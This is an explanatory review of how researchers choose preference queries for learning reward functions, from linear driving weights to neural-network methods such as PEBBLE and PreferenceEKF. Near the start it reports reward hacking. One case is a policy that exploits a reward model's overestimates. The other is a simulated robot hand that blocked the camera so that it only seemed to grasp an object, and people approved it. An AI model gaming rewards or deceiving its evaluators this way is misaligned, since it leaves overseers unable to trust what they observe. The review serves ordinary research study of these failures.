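Early clips come from a policy that acts at random. Labels on those clips can make the reward model accurate for random play, but as the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has labelled. Some of the model's predictions there will be too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out, because the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward and so moves towards the overestimates. Leike and colleagues call this reward hacking.

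If people keep answering, the strange behaviour soon appears in the clips. People mark it as worse than the alternative, the reward model lowers its estimate, and the policy shifts away from it. New comparisons therefore have to come from the policy's current behaviour. This is probably less of a problem in the Berkeley work, where the same five weights apply in every scene, so an answer about one scene also bears on the others. A neural network trained on clips of clumsy play may not judge skilled play correctly.

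Labels are still most valuable early on, when a bad reward model could send the policy in the wrong direction. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After T frames of training, the rate of new labels was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

so it had halved after 2 million frames and fallen to a quarter after 6 million. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the reward model trained on them before the policy began to learn. The later rate followed the same kind of formula with 5 million in place of 2 million, which puts more than half of the remaining labels in the first quarter of the run. The Atari reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, to give enough weight to the policy's current behaviour. With human contractors the schedule was only approximate, since they worked at uneven rates.

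More labelling doesn't help when the person can't see the mistake. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, but the people watching approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

### The same goal with different numbers

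Both teams wanted to ask few questions. Sadigh and colleagues say their goal is efficient learning. Christiano and colleagues wanted the agent to produce behaviour that people prefer "while making as few queries as possible", and one of their four requirements is that the method should need little human feedback. Leike and colleagues add that several hundred to several thousand comparisons are still too many for real-world problems.

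The query counts in the table below don't fairly measure which method asks better questions, because the Berkeley program had only five weights to estimate and already knew the equations of motion, whereas the OpenAI and DeepMind system had to learn both a reward and how to act from scratch. That takes a lot of practice, which is easy to get in a simulator and hard to get on a real machine. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) thought it was impractical at the time for physical systems to learn without a model of the robot, and they kept to simple rewards and actively chosen questions.

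| | Berkeley | OpenAI and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of five hand-made features | Neural network that scores each time step from observations and actions |
| What people compare | Two ways of driving through the same traffic scene | Two clips of one to two seconds, usually with different starting points |
| How the program finds a query | Builds a scene and two trajectories that maximise the volume removed | Samples pairs from the policy's recent behaviour and keeps the tenth on which three networks disagree most |
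| Who answers | A simulated driver, or participants judging by their own taste | Contractors with written instructions, the researchers, or a program that knows the true reward |
| Number of queries | 200 with the simulated driver, 10 per participant | 700 human queries per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game, 800 to 1,300 per new behaviour |
| What counts as success | Learned weights that point the same way as the true ones, and participants' ratings of the driving | A high score on the hidden true reward, or videos that show the intended new behaviour |

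## How did the Stanford group make the questions quicker to find and easier to answer?

The 2017 method built each question from scratch, which was slow. When Bıyık and Sadigh timed it at Stanford a year later, it took 79 seconds on average to produce a driving question and just over three minutes to produce one about a simulated swimming robot. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues used volume removal to question 15 people who were training a real robot arm. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found the questions tricky to understand. Choosing questions in batches shortens the wait, and a different scoring rule makes the questions easier to answer.

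### Ten questions at a time

After every answer, the original program drew new samples from its belief and searched for the best scene and trajectories. The batch version draws samples and chooses questions once for every ten questions. Instead of running an open-ended search, it chooses from a list of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, which it generates before the first question along with the feature difference ψ for each pair. To pick a batch, it draws 1,000 sets of weights from the belief, uses them to score the pairs, and selects ten. The person answers all ten before the program updates its belief. Several people can share a batch if they want the same thing.

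However, later questions in a batch can't build on the earlier answers. The ten highest-scoring questions also tend to be nearly identical, because slightly changing a trajectory barely changes a question's score, and near-duplicates can yield less information than different questions. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be any of the three from the first section, who value speed only, both features or distance only. Take the questions ψ = (10, −10) and ψ = (10, −4). In both, A is ten units faster than B, but it gives up ten units of distance in the first and four in the second. Under the logistic model, each question gives 0.78 bits on its own. Asking both gives 1.27 bits in total, while asking the first one twice gives only 0.96.

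Finding the best ten questions out of just 200 would mean comparing about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore tried four shortcuts, each of which starts from the 200 highest-scoring questions on the list:

- Greedy selection takes the top ten.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters with similar ψ and takes the most central question of each, called the medoid. It doesn't use the cluster's average, because there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ.
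- Boundary medoid selection first keeps only the questions on the outer edge of the cloud of ψ values, which are further apart, and then clusters those.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

On an artificial test task with a noisy simulated user, the system learned the most per question when it asked one at a time. Successive elimination came second, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection, with random questions last. Batching also weakens the worst-case guarantee, which Bıyık and Sadigh prove for greedy selection and successive elimination. They assume that only the best question in each batch removes any volume, so with batches of ten, the bound allows ten times as many questions as when asking one at a time.

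The savings in time were large:

| Task | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, batches of ten (successive elimination) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing a ball | 149.3 | 3.9 |

These are averages per question, so a batch of ten driving questions still takes nearly a minute to compute, but the person can then answer all ten in a row. The comparison also mixes two changes, because the batch version both groups its questions and chooses them from a ready-made list. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but note that a program asking one question at a time would have to redo the sampling and scoring after every answer, even with the list.

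On the lunar lander and ball-tossing tasks, asking one question at a time was slower, and the system learned less from each question. Bıyık and Sadigh think the search got stuck at poor local maxima, which can't happen when a program scores every item on a list. But in Sadigh's 2017 driving experiment, building questions had worked better than picking them from a list, so which works better seems to depend on the task.

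Bıyık and Sadigh then used successive elimination to choose 150 questions, on driving and on tossing a ball towards two baskets, which 10 people answered. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scene where the program fixed the speed and optimised only the steering. At the speeds in the table, computing 70 questions takes about six and a half minutes in batches and an hour and a half one at a time. As in 2017, most people had similar driving weights. Of the two exceptions, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second accepted some near-misses to keep up speed.

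The ball-tossing task revealed more varied tastes, and about 100 answers were enough. Some people wanted the ball in the near basket and others in the far one. Some of those who wanted the far basket would rather see a long throw miss than a ball land in the near basket, because the long throw at least looked like an attempt. The weights stayed uncertain for people who didn't know how to judge a ball that fell between the baskets. These differences are better evidence of personalisation than the 2017 study gave. But the researchers judged by eye when the behaviour was good enough, and they had no group answering random questions, so the study doesn't measure how many answers were saved by selecting the questions.

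### A better way to spread out a batch

The four shortcuts balance informative questions against varied ones by rules of thumb. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, replaced them with a single formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets of a list that makes subsets with similar items unlikely. For two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the probability of choosing the pair is, in the simplest version, proportional to

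q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

The similarity is 1 for two questions with the same ψ and falls towards 0 as their ψ values move apart. Two copies of a question therefore have zero probability of appearing together, however high their scores. For a batch of ten, the expression becomes the determinant of a ten-by-ten matrix of scores and similarities. Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard, so the program approximates it by adding one question at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the determinant most.

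Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) tested this in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions each and simulated users who made no mistakes. The new method learned best on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the fifth, the lunar lander. Both did better overall than simulated annealing, a general-purpose search that was given the same amount of time to look directly for a good batch. Each question took about 3 seconds to compute in a batch, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time.

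### Information gain

By 2024 the group had also changed how it scored a question. Under the logistic choice model, volume removal picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, even if the difficulty comes entirely from the person's indecision. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only information is that its owner wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, the robot shows the owner 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same.

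Their alternative is information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty about the weights that an answer removes on average:

I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)].

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits. Computing this directly would require a new belief for every candidate question and each possible answer. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut, because

P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer).

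The answer therefore changes the log-probability of the weights by exactly as much as knowing the weights would change the log-probability of the answer. Taking averages of the logarithms gives

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's own hesitation. The program can estimate both from the samples it already has, with about as much computation as volume removal needs. The three drivers show how the two rules differ under the logistic model:

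| Question | Volume-removal score | H(answer) | E[H(answer given w)] | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair, ψ = (0, 0) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Small difference, ψ = (1, −1) | 0.483 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.108 |
| Large difference, ψ = (10, −10) | 0.373 | 0.953 | 0.176 | 0.777 |

The first two questions have almost equally unpredictable answers, so their scores differ mainly because of the second term. That term lowers a question's score more the more the person would hesitate over it, so information gain favours easy questions without a separate term for ease.

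### Which version of volume removal the criticism applies to

The 2019 proof that identical pairs get the top score assumes that the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1 for any given weights. They do under the logistic model, but not under the clipped function that the 2017 program used to update its belief. With the clipped function, an identical pair scores zero, and two nearly identical speeds score close to zero.

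Bıyık and colleagues make a second criticism of volume removal using two imagined questions. On the first, which is hard to answer, every candidate gives A and B equal probability. On the second, which is easy, half of the candidates give A a probability of 1 and the other half give B a probability of 1. The logistic function scores both questions 0.5, so volume removal can't tell them apart. The clipped function scores the hard question 0 and the easy one 0.5.

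Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal had worked well in practice because its searches got stuck at local maxima before they reached a useless question. If a program also scored its questions with the clipped function, a simpler explanation is that useless questions never had high scores. The criticism does apply to the rule as described in the 2017 guarantee, which assumes the logistic model. The 2019 experiments also used a logistic choice model, so we can probably learn little about the clipped version from their results.

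### Were the questions really easier?

In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, information gain learned faster than volume removal on every task. The simulated users also made about three mistakes per run on average, compared with five or six under volume removal, and the difference was largest among the early questions. Random questions were only slightly harder to answer than those chosen by information gain, so much of the improvement in ease came from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal picked. Both methods chose from a list of 500,000 questions to make scoring faster. Information gain also did better on the three tasks where Bıyık and colleagues repeated the test with a continuous search instead.

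They also tested the rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and ball tossing, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. On all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions easier. On driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the two options apart. After those two tasks, participants compared a trajectory based on each set of learned weights, and preferred the one from information gain. The participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand, which probably made their answers more consistent.

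Another way to deal with hard questions is to let people say that the options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ to the logistic model, so that

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)])),

where R is the reward, and the formula for B is the same with A and B swapped. The remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, as in the experiments, a person facing two equally good options says so 46% of the time. If A is better by 3, they pick A 88% of the time, say "about equal" 10% of the time and pick B only 2% of the time.

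This option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both rules. Some of the benefit came from the information in the "about equal" answers. When the program discarded these answers, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks. The option still helped when each simulated user had a different threshold that the program didn't know.

With volume removal, the extra option also keeps an identical pair from getting the top score, but the pair still comes close. For three possible answers, the expected volume removed can't exceed 0.67, and an identical pair with δ = 1 reaches 0.64. This may be partly why information gain kept its lead even when users could call a tie.

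*Asking Easy Questions* claims a guarantee for information gain like the one for volume removal, but Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim in their 2020 journal article. Information gain has diminishing returns for a set of questions fixed in advance but not, in general, when each question depends on earlier answers. They also concede there that the volume-removal guarantee gives little indication of how well a program learns. The case for information gain therefore rests on the experiments and on the fact that it measures something closer to what the designer wants.

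### When to stop asking

Since information gain is measured in bits, a designer can weigh it against the cost of asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when even the best question scores below zero. The cost can be fixed or vary by question. In one experiment, they assigned a lower cost to questions in which a single feature differed much more than the others, since such questions may be easier to interpret.

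The practical difficulty is deciding how many bits of information a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set this cost by checking when learning levelled off for one group of simulated users, then tested it on new ones. The stopping rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

They also present a proof that this is the best time to stop, but it assumes that later questions are fixed in advance. When later questions can depend on earlier answers, a question that isn't worth asking on its own may still be useful because its answer shows what to ask next, so the rule can stop too early.

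### Asking for the reason as well

A comparison can't yield more than one bit of information, however well a program chooses it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, got more information from each question by also asking which feature was most responsible for the person's choice. Their driving task had seven features, so each question had 14 possible answers and could in principle yield up to 3.8 bits.

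The program needs a model of how people name features. Basu and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to name a feature if it differs a lot between the two trajectories and has a large weight in their reward:

P(feature f) ∝ exp(β w_f |ψ_f|),

where β measures how reliably people answer. Suppose A is one unit faster than B and also keeps one unit more distance. All three drivers from the running example would prefer A, so the comparison alone gives less than 0.01 bits. With β = 1, however, they would name speed as the reason with probabilities of 0.73, 0.45 and 0.27, which gives 0.11 bits. Asking for the reason can make a question useful even when everyone agrees on the better option.

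In simulation, the extra answers sped up learning, even when they were noisy. In the study with real people, ten participants answered 20 questions of each kind. They then compared the driving learned from each set of answers in ten new scenes, and chose the version learned with feature answers 74% of the time. Both versions used the same number of questions, but each question with a feature part required two answers, so the result doesn't show how much of a person's time the method saves.

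Participants also felt that thinking about features helped them compare the trajectories. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of their comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65 when each comparison came with a feature question. The increase is hard to interpret because the estimate is relative to the size of the reward difference, and the program picked pairs with smaller differences when it also asked about features.

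Letting simulated users skip the feature part when they were unsure improved learning further. But learning got much worse when Basu and colleagues added skipping to the program's model of the user so that it could plan for skips. In a test with one true reward function, after 40 questions the program assigned a probability of about 0.8 to weights close to the true ones if its model left out skipping, and only 0.23 if its model included it. The researchers suspect that volume removal, their method for choosing questions, works badly with this more accurate model of the user.

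Feature questions also require features that people can understand, such as "distance to the next car." A number inside a neural network usually isn't easy to name.

### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

Volume removal and information gain both choose questions to identify the weights, but people care about what the robot does. In a scene where a car can overtake by going one unit faster and keeping one unit less distance, only the speed-only driver wants to overtake, while the other two want to stay behind. If these are the only choices the car will ever face, there is no need to ask which of the two cautious drivers the person resembles.

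Wilde, Kulić and Smith showed how common this is in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020). They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task, computed the best path for each, and measured how bad that path would be for a user with different weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths fell into a few groups, because many different weights led to almost the same driving. This objection applies to volume removal under either choice model and to information gain.

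Wilde and colleagues work with costs, so lower is better. If P is the best path for one set of weights, its regret under another set w is

r = cost of P under w / cost of the best path under w.

A regret of 1 means that nothing is lost, and 1.2 means that the path's cost is 20% higher than it should be. For every pair of plausible sets of weights, the program finds the best path under each set and calculates its regret under the other. It adds the two regrets, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets. It shows the person the two paths with the highest result. Whichever path the person rejects, the answer moves the program away from a plausible and serious mistake. The questions also tend to be easy to answer, because a high regret means that the two paths differ a lot in ways that matter to the person.

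Wilde and colleagues had earlier grouped weights that share the same best path and tried to rule out as many groups as possible with each question, but in some problems no question could rule out more than a few. In simulations, the program learned good paths in fewer questions with the regret rule than with the leading alternative, and the questions were easier. The rule's main limitation is that the program must find the best path for any weights it considers, which is hard for many robots.

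Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what it means for two reward functions to be alike. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two sets of weights are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The program then picks the question after which two random draws from the updated belief will, on average, be most alike. Using the current belief for all the averages, it maximises

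Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) P(answer | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)].

The program can score every question with a single set of samples from the current belief. Information gain is the special case in which f is the log-probability of the weights given the answer.

In the overtaking example, let f be 1 if two drivers would make the same choice and 0 if they wouldn't. Before any question is asked, two drivers drawn at random from the belief agree with probability 0.56. The questions ψ = (10, −10) and ψ = (10, −4) each provide 0.78 bits, so information gain barely distinguishes them. But the first raises the expected agreement to 0.93 and the second only to 0.67. The first mainly separates the speed-only driver from the two cautious ones, which is the only distinction that affects the car's choice, while the second mostly separates the distance-only driver from the other two.

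Ellis and colleagues tested versions of f that compare two rewards by the answers they predict, by how they rank trajectories, or by their EPIC distance. EPIC is a published measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. In every test, simulated users answered questions in one setting and the program had to learn a reward for another. One test used questions about one model of robot arm to teach a different model of arm where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. Another used comparisons of comments on a veterinary forum to learn a measure of writing quality for a philosophy forum.

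The new rules learned rewards that transferred better than those learned with information gain in all three tests. Information gain should do worst in tests of transfer, since it ignores where the robot will use the reward. The tests therefore don't measure how much the new rules would help when training and use take place in the same setting. The method also needs samples from a belief over reward functions, and Ellis and colleagues leave extending it to deep neural networks for future work.

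## Does choosing the questions still help when the reward is a neural network?

Choosing the questions sometimes helps when the reward is a neural network, but less reliably than when the reward has only a handful of weights. On some simulated tasks, a network learned much more from chosen questions than from random ones, while on others choosing made no difference or did harm. This is partly because the best selection rules need samples from the belief about the reward, which are hard to get for a network.

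### Samples from a network

The Berkeley and Stanford methods used a random walk to draw samples from the belief. A walk through the thousands of weights in the OpenAI and DeepMind reward model would take far too long to repeat after every answer. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (2026) add that the belief over a network's weights can have many separate peaks, so a walk that starts near one may never reach the others. The linear reward did not have this problem.

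The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that serve as a few rough samples from the belief. The 2017 system used three. A program can score a question by the variance of the networks' predictions (disagreement), by how uncertain the answer is under their average prediction (entropy), or by information gain. The table shows all three scores for four imaginary questions, along with three networks' predictions of the chance that the person picks A.

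| Predictions | Disagreement (variance) | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Entropy gives the top score to a question that all three networks predict is a toss-up. Volume removal has the same flaw under the logistic model. Disagreement avoids this flaw but scores the second and third questions almost equally, even though the third would give nearly four times as much information. Raising the probability that the person picks A from 0.4 to 0.6 roughly doubles the odds, while raising it from 0.82 to 0.99 multiplies them by more than 20.

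### What the labs found

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement rule with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They replaced the rule with random selection but kept all three networks for computing the reward, so any difference came from the choice of questions. A program with access to the true reward answered 700 questions for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. They averaged the results over five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game.

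Christiano and colleagues published a learning curve for each task, but they don't name the tasks on which the rule made performance worse or explain why it did. With so few runs, some of the differences may be due to chance, but a rule that made many questions unnecessary should have shown a clear advantage on most tasks.

A year later, several of the same researchers went back to random selection. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each, usually together with recordings of an expert player. They write that they would ideally have selected clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but that using an ensemble's estimates did not improve on random selection and slowed down updates to the reward model. They report this in a single sentence of their method description,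 without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the 2017 ablation.

### Improving the pool of clips

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), from Berkeley, keeps the outline of the OpenAI and DeepMind system but makes two changes unrelated to the selection rule.

At the start of training, the policy acts at random, so its clips show little variety or purpose and people find them hard to judge. PEBBLE's first change is to have the policy explore for 10,000 time steps before people judge any clips, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. People's first questions are then about more varied and coherent behaviour. The second change is to recompute the reward for everything the policy has done so far whenever the reward model changes, so that the policy can keep learning from old attempts.

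With 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, PEBBLE matched ordinary reinforcement learning on three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also updated the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but even with more answers it could not match ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm. They then taught the hopper to do a backflip by answering 50 queries themselves, compared with the 900 that Christiano and colleagues had used.

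Lee and colleagues compared random selection, disagreement and entropy, using three networks as in 2017. On Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, both disagreement and entropy beat random selection over ten runs. On the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks, neither improved on random selection, which Lee and colleagues liken to the finding of Ibarz and colleagues. But simplicity can't fully explain the Atari result, because a game that the program receives only as pixels is hardly simpler than a walking robot whose joint positions it receives directly.

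### Teachers who make mistakes

Most of these experiments used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which depart from this ideal in one way each:

- The oracle always picks the clip with more true reward.
- The stochastic teacher answers with the probabilities of the logistic choice model.
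- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour.
- The equal teacher declares a tie when the two rewards are close.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a reward *t* steps before the end counts only 0.9^t as much.

Both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a network less confident in every label, did not solve the problem. All of these runs selected questions by disagreement, so they don't show whether mistakes would do more or less harm with random questions. On Quadruped, the equal and skipping teachers were more useful than the oracle, which fits the Stanford finding that people should be able to say "about equal".

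Lee and colleagues then compared more selection rules on Quadruped, using PEBBLE. Besides random selection, disagreement and entropy, they tried a coverage rule, which ignores uncertainty and spreads the questions out so that every other candidate pair is as close as possible to one of the chosen pairs. They also tried hybrid rules, which shortlist uncertain pairs and then choose a spread-out set from the shortlist. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage was no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

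With the equal teacher and 2,000 queries, the uncertainty rules produced better walking than the other rules, even though they received more ties and fewer clear preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain questions give the reward model a lot of information. Even a tie can be informative if the network had no good basis for predicting that the two clips deserve the same reward.

They also tested when to ask questions, which the 2017 method had concentrated near the start. Asking more questions early, asking more late, and spreading them evenly gave similar results on most tasks.

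*B-Pref* has influenced later work such as *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses disagreement in all its experiments on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies among the benchmark's rules. However, the evidence for disagreement in *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref* comes mainly from Quadruped, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary by task.

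### A curved reward with few features

The Stanford group took a different route. Instead of approximating the belief over a large network, they looked for a reward that could be more flexible than a weighted sum but still had a belief they could compute. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. It has no list of weights. It gives every trajectory an expected reward and a variance, and it links trajectories through a covariance, which in its basic form is

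k(A, B) = exp(−θ |Φ(A) − Φ(B)|²).

Two trajectories with the same features have a covariance of 1, which falls towards 0 as their features move apart. θ sets how quickly it falls. An answer about one pair therefore changes the estimates for similar trajectories but leaves those for very different trajectories about as uncertain as before. Since comparisons give information only about differences in reward, Bıyık and colleagues also fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary point.

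After an answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process. The program approximates it by finding the most probable rewards and fitting a normal distribution around that peak, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. It then predicts the answer to a new question with

P(A preferred) = N( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2σ² + g) ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the expected rewards, σ measures noise in the person's answers, g is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, and N is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic one. From these quantities, the program can compute an approximate information gain with a formula, without drawing any samples. For two identical trajectories, g is zero and so is the information gain.

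In simulated driving and ball tossing, Bıyık and colleagues generated true rewards that were either linear (weighted sums of the features) or quadratic. For the quadratic rewards, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model, and it learned much faster from chosen questions than from random ones. The linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, but the Gaussian process caught up within 200 questions.

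That last result depends on the test set. Bıyık and colleagues made their trajectories from random actions, so in most of them the car only moves back and forth a little or the robot misses the ball. They filtered the test set to spread it evenly over the possible behaviours. They warn that without enough filtering, random questions can look as good as chosen ones, or even better, because a model that has mostly learned about dull trajectories scores well on a test full of them. Whether the filtered test is fairer depends on the robot's task, which will require it to tell good throws apart but rarely to rank two misses.

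Their study with people is more convincing. Ten participants taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each participant secretly gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know where the targets were, and its only two features were the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward fits this task poorly because it can only favour harder or softer shots, aimed further left or right, so its best shot always lies at a corner of the range. Each person answered 15 questions for each method, in shuffled order, plus five random questions that tested the predictions.

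| Reward model and questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of choosing questions, since both used real people and the same reward model. The difference in accuracy was small, at 37 correct predictions out of 50 against 31, but statistically significant, as was the difference in ratings. Random questions with a suitable model also led to better-rated shots than chosen questions with an unsuitable one. Well-chosen questions can't make up for a linear model that can't represent a target in the middle, and with the linear model, the selection method kept choosing questions about shots at the edges.

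Gaussian processes become slow when there are many features, so they can't simply replace a network that reads pixels. The designer still has to choose a few features, although their exact form matters less than it did for the linear reward.

### A Kalman filter for the weights

Zhou and Bıyık's method, PreferenceEKF, brings information gain to neural networks. EKF stands for extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of these quantities and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each one is and how their errors are related. After each measurement, it updates the estimate:

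new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − predicted measurement).

In PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantities are the network's weights, the measurement is the person's answer, and the prediction comes from the logistic choice model. The Kalman gain, K, is large when the weights are uncertain and the prediction depends strongly on them. The filter is "extended" because it approximates the curved choice model with a straight line around the current estimate.

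For a network with 4,000 weights, the covariance matrix would have 16 million entries. Zhou and Bıyık therefore let the weights vary in only 200 directions. They write

w = w₀ + Dz,

where w is the full list of weights, w₀ is a fixed starting point, the columns of D are the 200 directions, and z says how far to move along each one. The covariance matrix for z has only 40,000 entries. The method works as follows:

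1. Ordinary training fits the network to eight labelled pairs, and the program saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
2. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the weights varied most between snapshots. These become D, and the last set of weights becomes w₀.
3. The filter starts with a normal distribution over z and updates it after each new answer.
4. To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z, converts each into a complete network, and uses their predictions to estimate the information gain of the available questions.

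Random directions work about as well when there are enough of them, and with them the method can start without labelled pairs.

Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with four alternatives on 12 simulated tasks, each with a fixed collection of trajectories. Every method could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and the simulated teacher got roughly 5–15% of the answers wrong. The alternatives were an ensemble of five networks; dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off a random part of it each time; a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network; and a random walk that samples only the last layer's weights. The score was the log-likelihood of the answers to 3,000 test questions, averaged over the whole run and rescaled, so methods that predicted accurately after few questions scored higher.

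| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of asking at random | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |

PreferenceEKF learned faster than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and about as fast as last-layer sampling. It kept its overall lead when every method used only five samples. But less than half of this advantage came from choosing questions. According to the table, PreferenceEKF with random questions would still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. The filter seems to be better at learning from the answers it gets, so selection adds less. The ensemble gained the most from selection, and it had more room to improve.

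PreferenceEKF's clearest benefit is speed. With chosen questions, it took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time, while last-layer sampling took 13 hours. The filter uses only the latest answer for each update, whereas the other methods also reprocess all the earlier ones. When Zhou and Bıyık limited every method to a similar amount of computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace did not learn properly. The filter's speed addresses one of the reasons Ibarz and colleagues gave for dropping selection.

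Zhou and Bıyık also measured calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. On the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, it came second to the ensemble with chosen questions. This test covered one task and three runs, so the ranking may not hold in general.

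When Zhou and Bıyık trained policies with the learned rewards, better reward models did not lead to better behaviour. All of the methods produced similar policies, which did about as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The policies learned from fixed collections of trajectories, and when such a collection contains mostly expert behaviour, an algorithm can do well by copying it and largely ignoring the reward. The experiment therefore isn't a very sensitive test of the rewards, so it leaves open whether asking fewer questions in this way helps a robot act better. Zhou and Bıyık also say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of today's large foundation models.

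### Why did disagreement disappoint the labs?

None of these researchers repeated the 2017 ablation while removing one suspected cause at a time. The later experiments test some of the possible explanations indirectly, on other tasks.

Three networks may be too few, but three were enough for a gain on Quadruped, and choosing questions by information gain helped ensembles of five a lot in Zhou and Bıyık's experiments. They also tried ensembles of up to 150 networks, with three runs per size. On their scale, 0 is perfect prediction and guessing scores about −0.69. The ensemble's final score stayed between −0.54 and −0.46 with 5 to 75 networks, rose to −0.31 with 100, and fell to −0.37 with 150. More networks can help, but adding a few to the labs' three might not have changed much.

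The disagreement rule itself is another possible cause, and the evidence for it is more direct. When Zhou and Bıyık replaced information gain with disagreement, PreferenceEKF did no better overall with chosen questions than with random ones. It did much worse on two tasks, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a large maze. It was using 100 samples, so disagreement can hurt performance even with plenty of samples. Information gain was the only one of the three rules that let all five methods do at least about as well as they did with random questions.

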